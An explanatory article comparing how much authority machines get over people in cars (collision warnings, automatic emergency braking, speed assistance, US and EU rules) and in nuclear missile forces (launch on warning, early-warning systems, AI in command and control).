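# Human override and automatic abort in cars and weapons

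## Degrees of machine authority in a car and in a missile force

Human override and automatic abort help determine whether a person or a machine has final authority when they share control of something that can kill. In an override, either the person or the machine cancels or replaces what the other is doing. A driver can steer against a lane-keeping system, and a braking system can slow a car whose driver still has a foot on the accelerator. An abort stops an action after someone has ordered or begun it but before it takes effect. Much of the research on sharing control began in aviation, but cars and nuclear missiles show the range of the problem better because a car leaves seconds to act and a missile attack leaves minutes.

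### Two deadlines

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, which applies to most US cars built from September 2029, includes a test for when a driver is heading for a stopped car and has not braked. The test starts when the moving car is 5.0 seconds from impact, at a distance in metres of 5.0 × (V₁ − V₂), where V₁ is the speed of the approaching car and V₂ the speed of the car ahead, both in metres per second. For a car approaching a stationary one at 80 km/h, the distance is 111 metres. The car must first warn the driver with a sound and a red symbol, then brake by itself in time to avoid contact. In some runs the tester also brakes, 0.9 to 1.1 seconds after the warning begins.

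The last moment at which braking can prevent a collision depends on the car's speed and the road's grip. A car travelling at speed v needs v²/2μg metres to stop, where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is 9.81 m/s². Dividing by v gives the time before impact at which full braking must begin, v/2μg. On the test track, where μ is 1.02, a car travelling at 80 km/h must start braking about 1.1 seconds before impact, when the stopped car is 25 metres ahead. The deadline is slightly earlier in practice because brakes take a moment to reach full force, and it is twice as early on a road with half the grip. A driver who needs one second to reach the pedal must therefore get the warning at least 2.1 seconds before impact. If the warning comes later, the driver can't stop the car in time, but a machine still can for another second.

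A US president told that Russian missiles are on their way would have at most twelve minutes to decide how to respond, according to an estimate quoted in Brown and Lewis's *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*. The paper puts the flight time of a land-based intercontinental missile (ICBM) at less than thirty minutes. The US launch procedure takes two minutes for ICBMs and twelve for missiles on submarines, which leaves at most twenty-eight minutes for ICBMs, or eighteen for submarine missiles, between the enemy launch and the president's order. In that time, satellites and radars must detect the launch, crews in the early-warning centres must identify the attack and describe it correctly before they report it upward, and senior commanders must lay out the president's options and the consequences of each.

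The available time can be much shorter. Burr (2001) estimates in *Launch on Warning*, a collection of declassified documents, that President Carter would have had three to seven minutes during one false alarm. Missiles launched from a submarine near the coast also arrive sooner than ICBMs. Phillips, in *No Launch on Warning*, cites a parliamentary report that US submarines off Norway could hit Moscow within fifteen minutes.

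Even with three minutes, the president has far more time than the driver, but the task is harder. A driver who looks up can see the stopped car, while a president has only a report that other people prepared from sensor data and must judge whether it is true.

### The ladder of machine authority

Machine authority means what a machine may do without a person's consent. The best-known scale for it comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) gives a simplified version with ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers a full set of options, then a shortlist, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 up, it acts without waiting for approval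 or a veto. It must inform the person afterward at level 7, but does so only on request at level 8 and only if its program determines that it should at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person entirely.

In lecture slides, Inagaki (2016) lists an extra level, 6.5, at which the computer announces its next action and then takes it, with no time for a veto. A car that warns the driver and then brakes, as in the US test, comes close to this level.

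For comparing cars with weapons, five rungs are enough.

| Rung | Nearest levels | In a car | In a missile force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | 2–3 | A display shows the distance to the car ahead | Satellites and radars report a launch |
| Warn | 4–5 | A tone and a red symbol urge the driver to brake | An alarm tells commanders that an attack is under way |
| Act unless overridden | 6–7 | The steering wheel stiffens against a dangerous turn, but the driver can push through | A launch would go ahead unless the president vetoed it in time (hypothetical) |
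| Refuse a human command | None | The steering ignores a turn into the path of another car | An electronic lock blocks arming without the right code |
| Act alone | 8–10 | A driverless car chooses its own manoeuvres | A computer would order retaliation with no person in the decision (hypothetical) |

The scale matches these categories only loosely in places. Level 5 belongs with warnings because the computer does nothing until the person approves. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the computer reports afterwards, and they do not specify whether the person can still undo the action. Refusal, in which the machine limits what the person can do, has no level of its own because the scale grades how much say the person has over the machine's actions.

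SAE International's engineering standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) grades systems from Level 0 to Level 5 by how much of the sustained work of driving they take over, whereas Sheridan and Verplank's levels grade how much say a person keeps over a decision. The SAE levels don't count warnings or momentary interventions such as automatic emergency braking, so a car that can brake without the driver's approval may still be Level 0.

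One system can operate at several levels of automation at once. Inagaki describes a later refinement of the scale that splits any task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, with a separate level for each. The US missile force shows why the split is useful. According to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a network of sensors detects a launch, and decision-support systems combine the readings into a single picture for commanders. Only the president can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. General Anthony Cotton, who headed US Strategic Command, told the Senate in 2025 that artificial intelligence would be central to modernising this network, and that human judgement would remain the final authority. Machines therefore do much of the gathering and a growing part of the analysis, but they stay at the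 two lowest levels for choosing an action.

The Soviet Union gave machines more authority. Brown and Lewis describe Perimeter, a semi-automatic system deployed in 1985. Its command missiles would have broadcast the launch order to surviving ICBMs from above the battlefield.

### Starting an action and stopping one

Override can mean starting an action that a person has omitted or stopping one that the person has chosen, and a designer can give a machine either power without the other. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, give a driving example of each. In the first, the car ahead slows sharply and a distracted driver does not brake. In the second, a driver is about to change lanes and has not noticed a faster car coming up from behind in the next lane. In both, the designer can let the computer warn the driver or let it act, by applying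 the brakes in the first example and holding back the steering in the second.

The computer also has to check the road and the driver in a different order for each task. To supply missing braking, it monitors the road and checks the driver only after it finds danger. It can easily measure whether the driver's foot is on the brake. To prevent a bad lane change, it monitors the driver and checks the road only after it detects an intention to move over. It has to infer that intention early, for instance from more frequent glances at the side mirror, and the inference can be wrong even when the sensors work perfectly.

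A machine can resist a person's action with soft or hard protection. Soft protection stiffens the steering wheel, but a determined driver can still turn it. Hard protection makes the car ignore steering input for a while, and the driver cannot override this.

In a missile force, the first power would let a machine launch a retaliation that no president had ordered, and the second would let it block or end a launch that a president had ordered. A state, like a car buyer, could want one power and reject the other.

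### Errors, safe states and aborts

Any machine above the lowest degree of authority can raise a false alarm, which signals a danger that is absent, or commit a miss, which is a failure to signal one that is present. Inagaki and Sheridan write the false-alarm rate as P("U"|S) and the miss rate as P("S"|U), where U and S are situations that really are unsafe or safe, and the letters in quotation marks are the computer's classification. Waiting for more data can lower the false-alarm rate, but a later warning leaves the person less time to respond.

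Steel plates over roadworks may cause false alarms in cars. The Code of Federal Regulations therefore includes a test in which a car approaches a plate 2.4 by 3.7 metres, and the automatic system must add less than 0.25 g to the deceleration that the driver's own braking would produce. In the best-known false alarm involving weapons, in January 1995, Russian early-warning sensors picked up a Norwegian research rocket and officers told President Yeltsin of a possible American attack.

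A car's cruise control can miss a vehicle that cuts in and keep following the one beyond it. Inagaki points out that the driver may delay braking, believing that the system has detected the vehicle that cut in. For weapons, Phillips reports that Russia's warning network had gaps after the Soviet collapse, including a corridor along which missiles could reportedly approach without triggering a warning early enough to assess.

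A safe state is a condition in which the system does no further harm. The standard term for cars, quoted by Inagaki (2016), is "minimal risk condition", which means a condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. An example is a car parked off the road. A missile in its silo can also have a safe state. Brown and Lewis list a proposal to isolate each US Minuteman missile from outside launch signals by pinning open a safety switch. A missile in flight has no comparable state unless designers build one in.

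Control also has to pass from one party to the other in a handover. In a car at SAE Level 3, the driver need not watch the road constantly but must take over within a certain time of a takeover request. Inagaki warns that this transfer can fail. In a missile force, control passes from the crew to the missile's guidance system at launch. This handover goes only one way, since the crew cannot recall an ICBM.

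Either a person or the machine itself can trigger an abort. In a command abort, a person gives the order and the machine carries it out, as when a driver cancels an automated lane change halfway through. The equivalent for a missile would be a coded radio signal from a commander that destroyed or disarmed it in flight, which is one form of post-launch abort. In an automatic abort, the machine acts by itself when a set condition is met. A car might break off a lane change if it detects a vehicle alongside, and a missile might disarm itself if it strays from its planned path.

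Every abort has a point after which it is no longer useful. In an airline take-off, that point is a speed called V1, which the pilots calculate beforehand. If an engine fails below V1, they stop on the runway, but above it they must take off and then make an emergency landing. According to Inagaki, they have one or two seconds to recognise the failure, decide what to do and begin stopping the aircraft.

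### Launch on warning

The president's deadline is so tight largely because of a policy called launch on warning. Phillips defines it as a policy under which leaders must decide whether to retaliate, and must do so early enough for their missiles to leave before any incoming warhead explodes. The US military calls this "launch under attack", which the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined in the late 1970s as a launch after warning and before the first impact. The two definitions match, although some officials and historians have used "launch under attack" for a response that waits for the first explosions.

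The pressure to adopt such a policy comes from the vulnerability of missiles in fixed silos. Deterrence depends on convincing an enemy that any attack will bring retaliation. An enemy who knows where the silos are can target them in advance, and a large enough first salvo against silos, command posts and communications might leave little to retaliate with. Missiles launched on warning would be gone before the attacker's warheads arrived. Submarines at sea are much harder to find, so their missiles do not have to be launched on warning.

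Faster-launching missiles made the option practical. Burr recounts that early liquid-fuelled ICBMs took up to fifteen minutes to launch, about as much warning as the first missile-detecting radars gave. The solid-fuelled Minuteman could launch in seconds. In 1962 the Secretary of the Air Force told President Kennedy that twenty of them could launch within thirty seconds.

Under a system that President Eisenhower approved in 1958, bombers could take off on a warning and circle near the Arctic until they received orders to attack or return. ICBMs could not be called back, and in 1960 planners at the National Security Council doubted that US doctrine would allow the launch of such "irrecallable" missiles based on a warning system alone. Burr dates the first confirmed launch-on-warning option in the US nuclear war plan to 1979. Phillips thinks the practice is older, because former Strategic Air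 Command personnel remember it from the early 1970s. A 2013 directive required the Pentagon to look for ways to rely less on launch on warning while keeping the ability to do it.

Designers and strategists have taken four positions on how much authority a machine should have in a car or a missile force. Some would let it only warn. Others would let it act if a person can override it. A third group would let it refuse a human command, and a fourth would let it act without a human taking part in the decision. They disagree about whether people correct a machine in time, how often its warnings are false, how much harm a mistaken stop would do, and who is responsible for the result.

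## The case for machines that only warn

Some people favour warning-only systems, which alert a person to danger but take no action themselves. They argue that a driver or a president who must answer for what happens must also make the final decision, and that the machine should improve what that person knows. The classic statement of this argument is *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991), which Billings wrote for cockpit designers while working at NASA.

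### From responsibility to command

Billings's argument has six steps.

1. The pilot bears the ultimate responsibility for a safe flight. Billings takes this as given.
2. A person with that responsibility needs the authority to meet it, so the pilot must be in command. US aviation regulations give the pilot in command almost unlimited authority for this purpose.
3. Command requires involvement. The pilot must have an active part in the flight, either by flying the aircraft or by managing the people and machines that do.
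4. Involvement requires information. The pilot needs a continuing flow of it about the state and progress of the flight.
5. The pilot must be able to monitor the machines, because they can fail. The machines must behave predictably, because a pilot recognises a fault as a departure from normal behaviour.
6. The machines must also monitor the pilot, because people fail too. Each must know what the other is trying to do, or neither can tell a mistake from a plan.

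A warning informs the pilot and lets the machine report a human error without taking over. Billings counted the autopilot as one of the pilot's tools and did not conclude that machines should never act. The warning-only position applies his principle of command more strictly, to the moment when the machine's assessment differs from the person's.

Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour*, makes the same distinction for cars. A warning leaves the driver to decide whether to obey it, so it fits both the human-centred principles and the Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty that requires drivers to keep their vehicles under control in all circumstances. A machine that brakes or steers on its own takes authority from the driver, and Inagaki finds it not fully compatible with either.

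Billings also argued on practical grounds that people should stay in command, because they can cope with failures that no designer foresaw. They can pick out a signal from noise, reason under uncertainty and apply old experience to a new problem. One of his examples is a United Airlines DC-10 that lost its flight controls after an engine failure in 1989, and whose crew steered with the remaining engines. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) makes the same point about air traffic control.

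Cockpit warnings had a good record by then. US airliners began to carry ground-proximity alarms in 1975, and accidents in which crews flew a working aircraft into the ground fell sharply. The alarm only alerted the pilots, who had to pull up themselves. But airline pilots practise responding to such alarms, and most drivers never do.

### Collision, lane and blind-spot warnings

A forward collision warning uses radar, a camera or both to measure the distance to the vehicle ahead and how fast the gap is closing. The computer divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time to collision, and sounds an alarm when that time falls below a threshold. Lane departure warning uses a camera to track the lane markings. The computer estimates when a wheel will cross the line and sounds a tone or vibrates the steering wheel, unless the driver has signalled. Blind-spot warning typically uses radar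 at the rear corners of the car to detect a vehicle in the next lane, and lights a symbol in the door mirror.

Suppose a car at 100 km/h comes up behind a lorry doing a steady 60 km/h. The closing speed is 40 km/h, or 11.1 m/s. With a threshold of 2.7 seconds, the alarm sounds when the gap is 11.1 × 2.7 = 30 metres. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to reach the brake uses up 16.7 metres of that gap, leaving 13.3. If the car then brakes at 7 m/s² on a dry road, the gap shrinks by another 11.1² / (2 × 7) = 8.8 metres before the car slows to the lorry's speed, so it avoids the crash by about 4.5 metres.

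On a wet road that allows braking at only 3.5 m/s², the car needs 17.6 metres to brake and hits the lorry with a speed difference of about 20 km/h. A distracted driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react on the dry road has 2.2 metres left to brake and hits the lorry with a speed difference of about 35 km/h.

A threshold of 4 seconds would prevent both crashes, because the alarm would sound at 44 metres. But an attentive driver who always pulls out to overtake at 35 metres would get a false alarm every time, and would get none with the shorter threshold. The distance and closing speed are the same whether the driver is about to overtake or is looking at a phone, so no threshold can separate the two. The computer would need information about the driver's intent, as Billings's last step requires.

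A car that brakes by itself can wait longer before it intervenes, and it prevents more crashes than a car that only warns. Inagaki adds that even a timely warning can fail. A distracted driver may not cope with the situation, and another may misinterpret the warning in a way that seems reasonable and ignore it.

### Intelligent speed assistance

European Union law applies this idea to speeding. Since 2024, new cars sold there have had to include intelligent speed assistance, which reads the speed limit from road signs, digital maps or both and responds when the driver exceeds it. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) lets manufacturers choose among three kinds of warning and a reduction in engine power.

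| Response | When it starts | When it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Flashing symbol, then a sound | Symbol within 1.5 seconds; sound after 3 to 6 seconds of steady speeding | Sound lasts at most 5 seconds |
| Flashing symbol, then a vibrating or stiffer accelerator pedal | Same as above | Pedal feedback lasts at most 12 seconds |
| Stiffer accelerator pedal alone | Within 1.5 seconds | After at most 20 seconds |
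| Reduced engine power | Within 1.5 seconds | When the driver slows to the limit or overrides it |

The delay before the warning sounds depends on how far the driver is over the speed limit. In a 50 km/h zone, a driver holding 65 km/h hears it after 3 seconds, and a driver holding 52 km/h hears it after 6 seconds. The warnings have time limits to reduce annoyance.

The driver keeps the final say under all four. The driver can override the power reduction by pressing the accelerator harder, and manufacturers may not require pushing the pedal to the floor. The driver can also switch off the warning or the whole system, but it comes back on at the next start. The owner's manual must explain that the driver remains responsible for obeying the actual limit. British stakeholders interviewed for the University of Sheffield's *Promoting Intelligent Speed Assistance to Reduce UK Road Traffic Crashes*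 (2025) also saw an override as a condition for making the system compulsory.

The option with a sound was controversial from the start. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, opposed it in its *Response to the draft delegated act on Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA)*. The group pointed out that nobody had tested the proposed sequence of sounds in a trial or simulator. It also cited a 2020 study in which drivers rated sounds the most annoying kind of feedback, and a carmakers' survey in which the likelihood of drivers switching them off was 90%. The European Commission recorded similar doubts during its consultation but kept the option.

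Accuracy is another problem. To win approval, a system must identify the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance in a road test, and for at least 80% on each of three types of road. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, instead counted how often the system was right when the limit changed. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports the results for three cars. The worst, an MG ZS, was right for 91.3% of the distance but at only 74.3% of the changes. The best, a BMW i5, scored 98.4% and 90.3%. The two measures differ because a long motorway stretch under one limit adds many correct kilometres but only one correct reading. Drivers notice the mistakes at the changes, where the car may start warning about a limit that doesn't apply.

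The evidence that speed assistance works comes mostly from systems that do more than warn. *Intelligent speed assistance in fleet management* (Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues, 2026) collected the experience of 13 commercial fleets whose vehicles limit their own speed, and most of the fleets found that speeding fell. These fleets chose the technology and could instruct their employees to use it, so private drivers may respond differently. *ISA best practices* (2026), a guide from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, cites research showing that speeding dropped substantially with systems that limit the throttle.

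The public seems more willing to accept warnings than automatic intervention. According to IIHS's *Intelligent speed assistance protocol* (2026), more than 60% of US drivers in a 2025 survey would accept a system that warned them when they were speeding, while about half would accept one that slowed the car.

### Drivers who switch warnings off

Drivers can find a warning harder to accept in daily use than in a survey. In 2021, Klingegård and Larsson questioned 1,822 Swedish drivers about the systems in their cars for *System Limitation Experiences by Swedish Drivers Using ACC and LKA*. Of the 997 who had lane departure warning, 243 (24%) did not use it, compared with 38 (5%) of the 718 who had blind-spot detection. The researchers recruited through a Facebook advertisement and caution that their respondents do not represent all Swedish drivers, but the difference between the two systems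 is large.

The difference suggests that drivers object to particular warnings more than to warnings in general. A blind-spot symbol is easy to ignore until the driver wants to change lanes, but a lane alarm can interrupt whenever a wheel touches a line. Klingegård and Larsson also asked 461 users of lane-keeping assistance, which steers the car back into its lane, when they had been unable to keep the system on. Of these users, 48% cited bad weather, 45% glare and 27% complex traffic. Snow and low sun probably affect lane warnings too, because both systems rely on detecting lane markings.

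Professional drivers also switch off assistance systems. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) describes a survey of more than 500 truck drivers, of whom 59% did not use their assistance systems continuously and nearly one in five switched them off often. More drivers turned off lane-keeping assistance (56%) than any other system, followed by intelligent speed assistance.

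Drivers are more tolerant of a machine that makes driving easier. In FIA Region I's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2026), a survey for a federation of motoring clubs, only 12.8% of drivers switched off adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Cruise control regularly makes long drives easier, while a collision warning may be useful once in several years, and in the meantime the driver mostly notices its false alarms. Safety experts cited in Doyle's *Drivers are turning off safety systems because they don't trust them* (2026) also blame repeated inaccuracies.

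Better data may follow, because the European rule requires carmakers to report how far or how long people drive with speed assistance on and off, and how often they override the speed limit it shows. Approval authorities had to start sending the combined figures to the Commission in July 2024.

Reliable warnings can cause the opposite problem. Billings describes cockpit alarms that designers added as a backup, in case pilots missed an item on a checklist. After the alarms had worked dependably for years, some crews treated them as the main check. Before two airliner accidents, at Detroit and Dallas, the crews apparently did not check that their aircraft were set up for take-off, and the alarm that should have caught the mistake failed. This automation bias undermines the case for machines that only warn, because a pilot who waits for the alarm is no longer monitoring the machine.

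### Missile warning and what commanders believe

A missile-warning network gives a leader information but does not fire weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) quotes the official US requirement that the warning be "unambiguous, reliable, accurate, timely, survivable, and enduring". Accuracy and timeliness conflict here, as they do in a car.

The argument for only warning is stronger for missiles than for cars, because a car that brakes by mistake can speed up again, while an ICBM can't be called back. A person can also weigh evidence outside the sensor data, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when he judged a missile alarm to be false. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that a computer may detect a launch correctly and still lack the political and military context needed to determine whether the launch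 is a threat.

Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thinks that keeping machines out of the launch decision leaves the larger danger in place. In a September speech, *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations* (Shanahan, 2026), he said that the most consequential risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true" and from faster decision cycles. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that people should control the use of nuclear weapons, but such an agreement doesn't cover the information those people act on.

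His 2025 article explains how this could happen. Intelligence sensors, conventional weapons and planning software all contribute to the information that reaches a president, although most of them are outside the nuclear command system. An error in one can spread to others that rely on its output. An analyst might use a language model to draft an assessment, and a second analyst might use that assessment in a nuclear plan without knowing where it came from. The president would then have full authority over the decision but would not know that AI had shaped the options. Shanahan adds that there may be no time to ask about this in a real crisis.

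The Pentagon already uses AI for this surrounding work. According to the defence website War on the Rocks, it is concentrating its use of AI on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and back-office tasks, and used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in the war with Iran.

An incident during that war resembles the one Shanahan fears. In the spring, a report circulated across the US military that wrongly identified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) says that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had produced the report with a large language model, and that the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China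 ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) says that US forces came close to boarding and that the account rests on four anonymous sources. The language model had no authority over any ship or weapon. The case did not involve a nuclear decision, and people had more time than a missile warning would allow.

Too much information could also cause trouble, even if it were all true. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) warns that AI could overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis and amplify the blind spots in their thinking. Billings similarly worried that pilots who receive too much information in the cockpit may fix on one part and miss the rest.

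Supporters of better warning systems reply that the same technology could give leaders more time to deliberate. If software combines satellite and radar data two minutes sooner, the president can have two more minutes, a large gain when the total is at most twelve. Agahi also describes ways to make warnings more accurate. Northrop Grumman, a US defence company, has been developing software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Other programs could compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or recognise that a faulty sensor had produced the alarm. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, General Cotton of US Strategic Command said in 2024 that advanced AI could improve decision-making, but he also called for research into cascading risks.

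Shanahan accepts that AI could improve early warning and help stabilize a crisis, but he judges that the risks of much faster decisions or less human involvement probably outweigh the benefits. The disagreement is partly about how the time saved would be used. A president could use it to check the evidence, but commanders could also come to expect an earlier order. Shanahan wants leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment behind a nuclear option. A president who knew this could use some of the extra time to ask what the original sensors had detected.

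## The case for machines that act but can be overridden

Better warnings can help a president who has minutes to think, but they do little for a driver one second from a crash. Many engineers therefore want the machine to act when the person is too late, as long as the person can cancel the action. Inagaki and Sheridan defend this view. They agree with Billings that people usually hold command because they bear responsibility, but point out that authority is useless to someone who has no time to exercise it. They add that it may be unwise to blame that person for an accident merely because he or she had full authority.

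Their remedy is "machine-initiated trading of authority", in which the machine takes control for a while without asking. They suggest also letting the person take control back. For example, a car could brake without the driver's agreement, and the driver could then override it.

### The driver who has not braked

Inagaki and Sheridan work out the odds for a driver who has not braked although the car ahead is slowing sharply. As before, U and S mean unsafe and safe, and quotation marks show the computer's classification. A means that the driver is braking, NA means that the driver is taking no action, and the vertical bar means "given that". Three probabilities matter:

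- P("U"|U) is the chance that the computer recognises an unsafe situation.
- P("NA"|NA) is the chance that it recognises that the driver is not braking.
- P(IA|warning) is the chance that the driver, on hearing a warning, initiates an action that avoids the accident.

If the computer can only warn, the chance of preventing the accident is

P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(IA|warning).

If it can brake, the chance is

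P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA).

The last factor is gone because the computer no longer depends on the driver's response. That factor can't be greater than 1, so braking always prevents at least as many accidents as warning, and it prevents more whenever some drivers ignore the warning or react too slowly. The model assumes that the computer's two kinds of error are independent. It also counts every correct intervention as a prevented accident, which overstates the benefit on an icy road.

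Suppose the computer recognises 95% of unsafe situations and 99% of drivers who are not braking, and 70% of drivers respond to a warning in time. A warning then prevents 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.70 = 66% of the accidents, and automatic braking prevents 0.95 × 0.99 = 94%. In 1,000 such emergencies, automatic braking prevents about 280 more accidents than a warning.

The drawback of automatic braking comes from the false-alarm rate, P("U"|S). In both designs, the chance of a wrong response on a clear road is P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA). Checking whether the driver is braking doesn't prevent these errors, because a driver on a clear road has no reason to brake and the computer correctly detects that the driver isn't braking. The error causes a needless sound in one car but sudden braking in the other, and the car behind may run into it.

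If the computer makes this mistake once in 10,000 safe situations, and a fleet meets 10 million safe situations for every 1,000 emergencies, the fleet has 280 fewer accidents but brakes needlessly 990 times. Leaving aside the annoyance of false warnings, this is worthwhile if an average needless braking does less than about 28% of the harm of an average accident. Most needless brakings cause no collision, so that limit looks easy to meet. If the computer made the mistake ten times as often, however, the limit would fall below 3%.

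The computer can also brake when the driver is already braking, if it fails to detect the driver's foot on the pedal. Inagaki and Sheridan expect this to be rare and mostly harmless, since the driver would only feel the car brake somewhat harder than expected.

They also report driving-simulator experiments that Inagaki ran with two colleagues in 2007 and 2008. When drivers disregarded warnings, automatic braking prevented accidents that warnings alone did not, and the drivers accepted it well. They were less willing to accept a machine that blocked a lane change they had chosen to make. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people may welcome a machine that does what they failed to do and resent one that stops them from doing what they want. The simulated computer never made a mistake, though, so the experiments could not show how drivers would feel after their car had braked unnecessarily.

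### From detection to full braking

Automatic emergency braking uses the same sensors as a forward collision warning. The computer tracks an object over several readings, which helps it discard stray reflections, and predicts whether the car will hit the object. If so, the car warns the driver. It may also raise the pressure in the brake lines so the brakes respond faster, and some cars brake lightly at this stage.

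If the driver still does nothing, the computer applies the brakes fully (crash imminent braking). If the driver brakes too gently, the computer adds the missing force (dynamic brake support).

Preparing the brakes early shortens the stopping distance. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 9 m/s² stops in 10.7 metres if the brakes reach full force instantly, but needs 12.8 metres if they take 0.3 seconds to build up. Those extra metres, about two, can determine whether the car stops short of a pedestrian.

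Drivers typically override automatic braking by pressing the accelerator hard, and in many cars also by steering sharply. The United Nations regulation on these systems in cars describes an override as a deliberate action that shows the driver is aware of the emergency, and gives flooring the accelerator as an example. A light touch would be a poor signal of awareness, because a distracted driver may have left a foot on the pedal.

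The override works better against long mistakes than short ones. If a car brakes needlessly at 9 m/s² and the driver takes one second to override it, the car has already slowed by 32 km/h. The override keeps the car from coming to a halt on a motorway, but it can't prevent the braking in the first second, when a driver following closely has the least time to respond.

### What braking adds to a warning

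The newest large measurement comes from PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers share data with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Its *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) matched the equipment records of 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 with police crash reports from 16 states. The reports included 7.7 million of these vehicles, 2.1 million of them in the kinds of crash that the systems are meant to prevent.

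The analysts did not know how far each car had driven, so they couldn't calculate crashes per kilometre. They instead used crashes in which a car was struck from behind as a measure of how much it was on the road, since its own automatic braking should have little effect on those. In its simplest form, the calculation is

reduction = 1 − (striking ÷ struck, with braking) / (striking ÷ struck, without braking).

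Suppose cars without the system hit another car from behind 100 times for every 100 times another car hits them. If cars with the system do so only 51 times for every 100, the reduction is 49%. The analysts also adjusted for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit, and corrected for the newest cars having fewer crashes overall.

| Front-to-rear crashes | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
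|---|---|---|
| All | 49.1% | 48.5–49.7% |
| Moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8–56.8% |
| Fatal or serious injury | 41.8% | 36.2–46.9% |

The reduction for all crashes rose from 45.5% in model years 2015–2017 to 51.6% in 2021–2023, so the technology seems to have improved. But automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists reduced the crashes it targets by only 8.5%.

These figures do not isolate the effect of braking. Every car with automatic braking also had a collision warning, and the analysis compares cars with both systems to cars without automatic braking. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), which used the same data, explains that too few newer cars had only the warning to justify a separate analysis. The records also show which systems the factory installed but not whether the driver had left them on.

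Older estimates separate the effect of warning from that of automatic braking. In 2017 Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) compared the crash rates of cars with and without these systems. She estimated that warning alone reduced rear-end striking crashes by 27%, and that warning with automatic braking reduced them by 50%. Her results fit Inagaki and Sheridan's model, although the cars she studied are now old.

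In an institute study of trucks in 2020, however, trucks with a collision warning had 22% fewer crashes than trucks with neither system, while those with automatic braking had only 12% fewer, according to Truckinginfo's *Proposed Rule Would Require Automatic Emergency Braking, Stability Control*. It would be surprising if adding automatic braking to a warning made it less effective. Differences between the companies that bought each system, or between their drivers or routes, could explain the result.

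In the more recent PARTS data, lane departure warning alone did not significantly reduce crashes in which cars drifted off the road. Cars that also steered back into the lane had 5.3% fewer of these crashes, and 9.2% fewer of those causing moderate or worse injuries. The benefit of steering is small, perhaps partly because many drivers turn lane systems off.

### The US braking rule

Nearly all new US cars have automatic braking because 20 carmakers voluntarily pledged in 2016 to include it. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have met the pledge's last target, for heavier pickups and vans. But the pledge set a low standard. A car could qualify by slowing by at least 10 mph (16 km/h) in either of two tests, one at 12 mph and the other at 25 mph. Slowing from 25 to 15 mph takes only about a sixth as much braking energy as stopping the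 same car from 50 mph.

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127), which NHTSA issued in May 2024, requires much more. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), a car must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph (100 km/h). It must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph (145 km/h) when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph (72 km/h) for a pedestrian. It must detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness. NHTSA estimates that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

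Most carmakers must comply by September 1, 2029, and small-volume manufacturers have another year. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving both deadlines back by two years, but the original dates were still in force in early December. The title of NHTSA's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, is misleading because the change will take effect only if the agency adopts a final rule after public comment.

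NHTSA bases the proposal on preliminary tests of 2025 models, which had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speeds and in low light. The agency is also asking for data on needless braking and its risks. Both problems matter because making a system more sensitive to dimly lit pedestrians may also make it brake more often for shadows.

The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), has also petitioned the federal appeals court in Washington to review the rule. The group's president had earlier said that the standard would frustrate drivers and make vehicles more expensive without really improving safety. In February 2025 the court put the case on hold at the government's request, and Harris and colleagues found it still on hold in April 2026.

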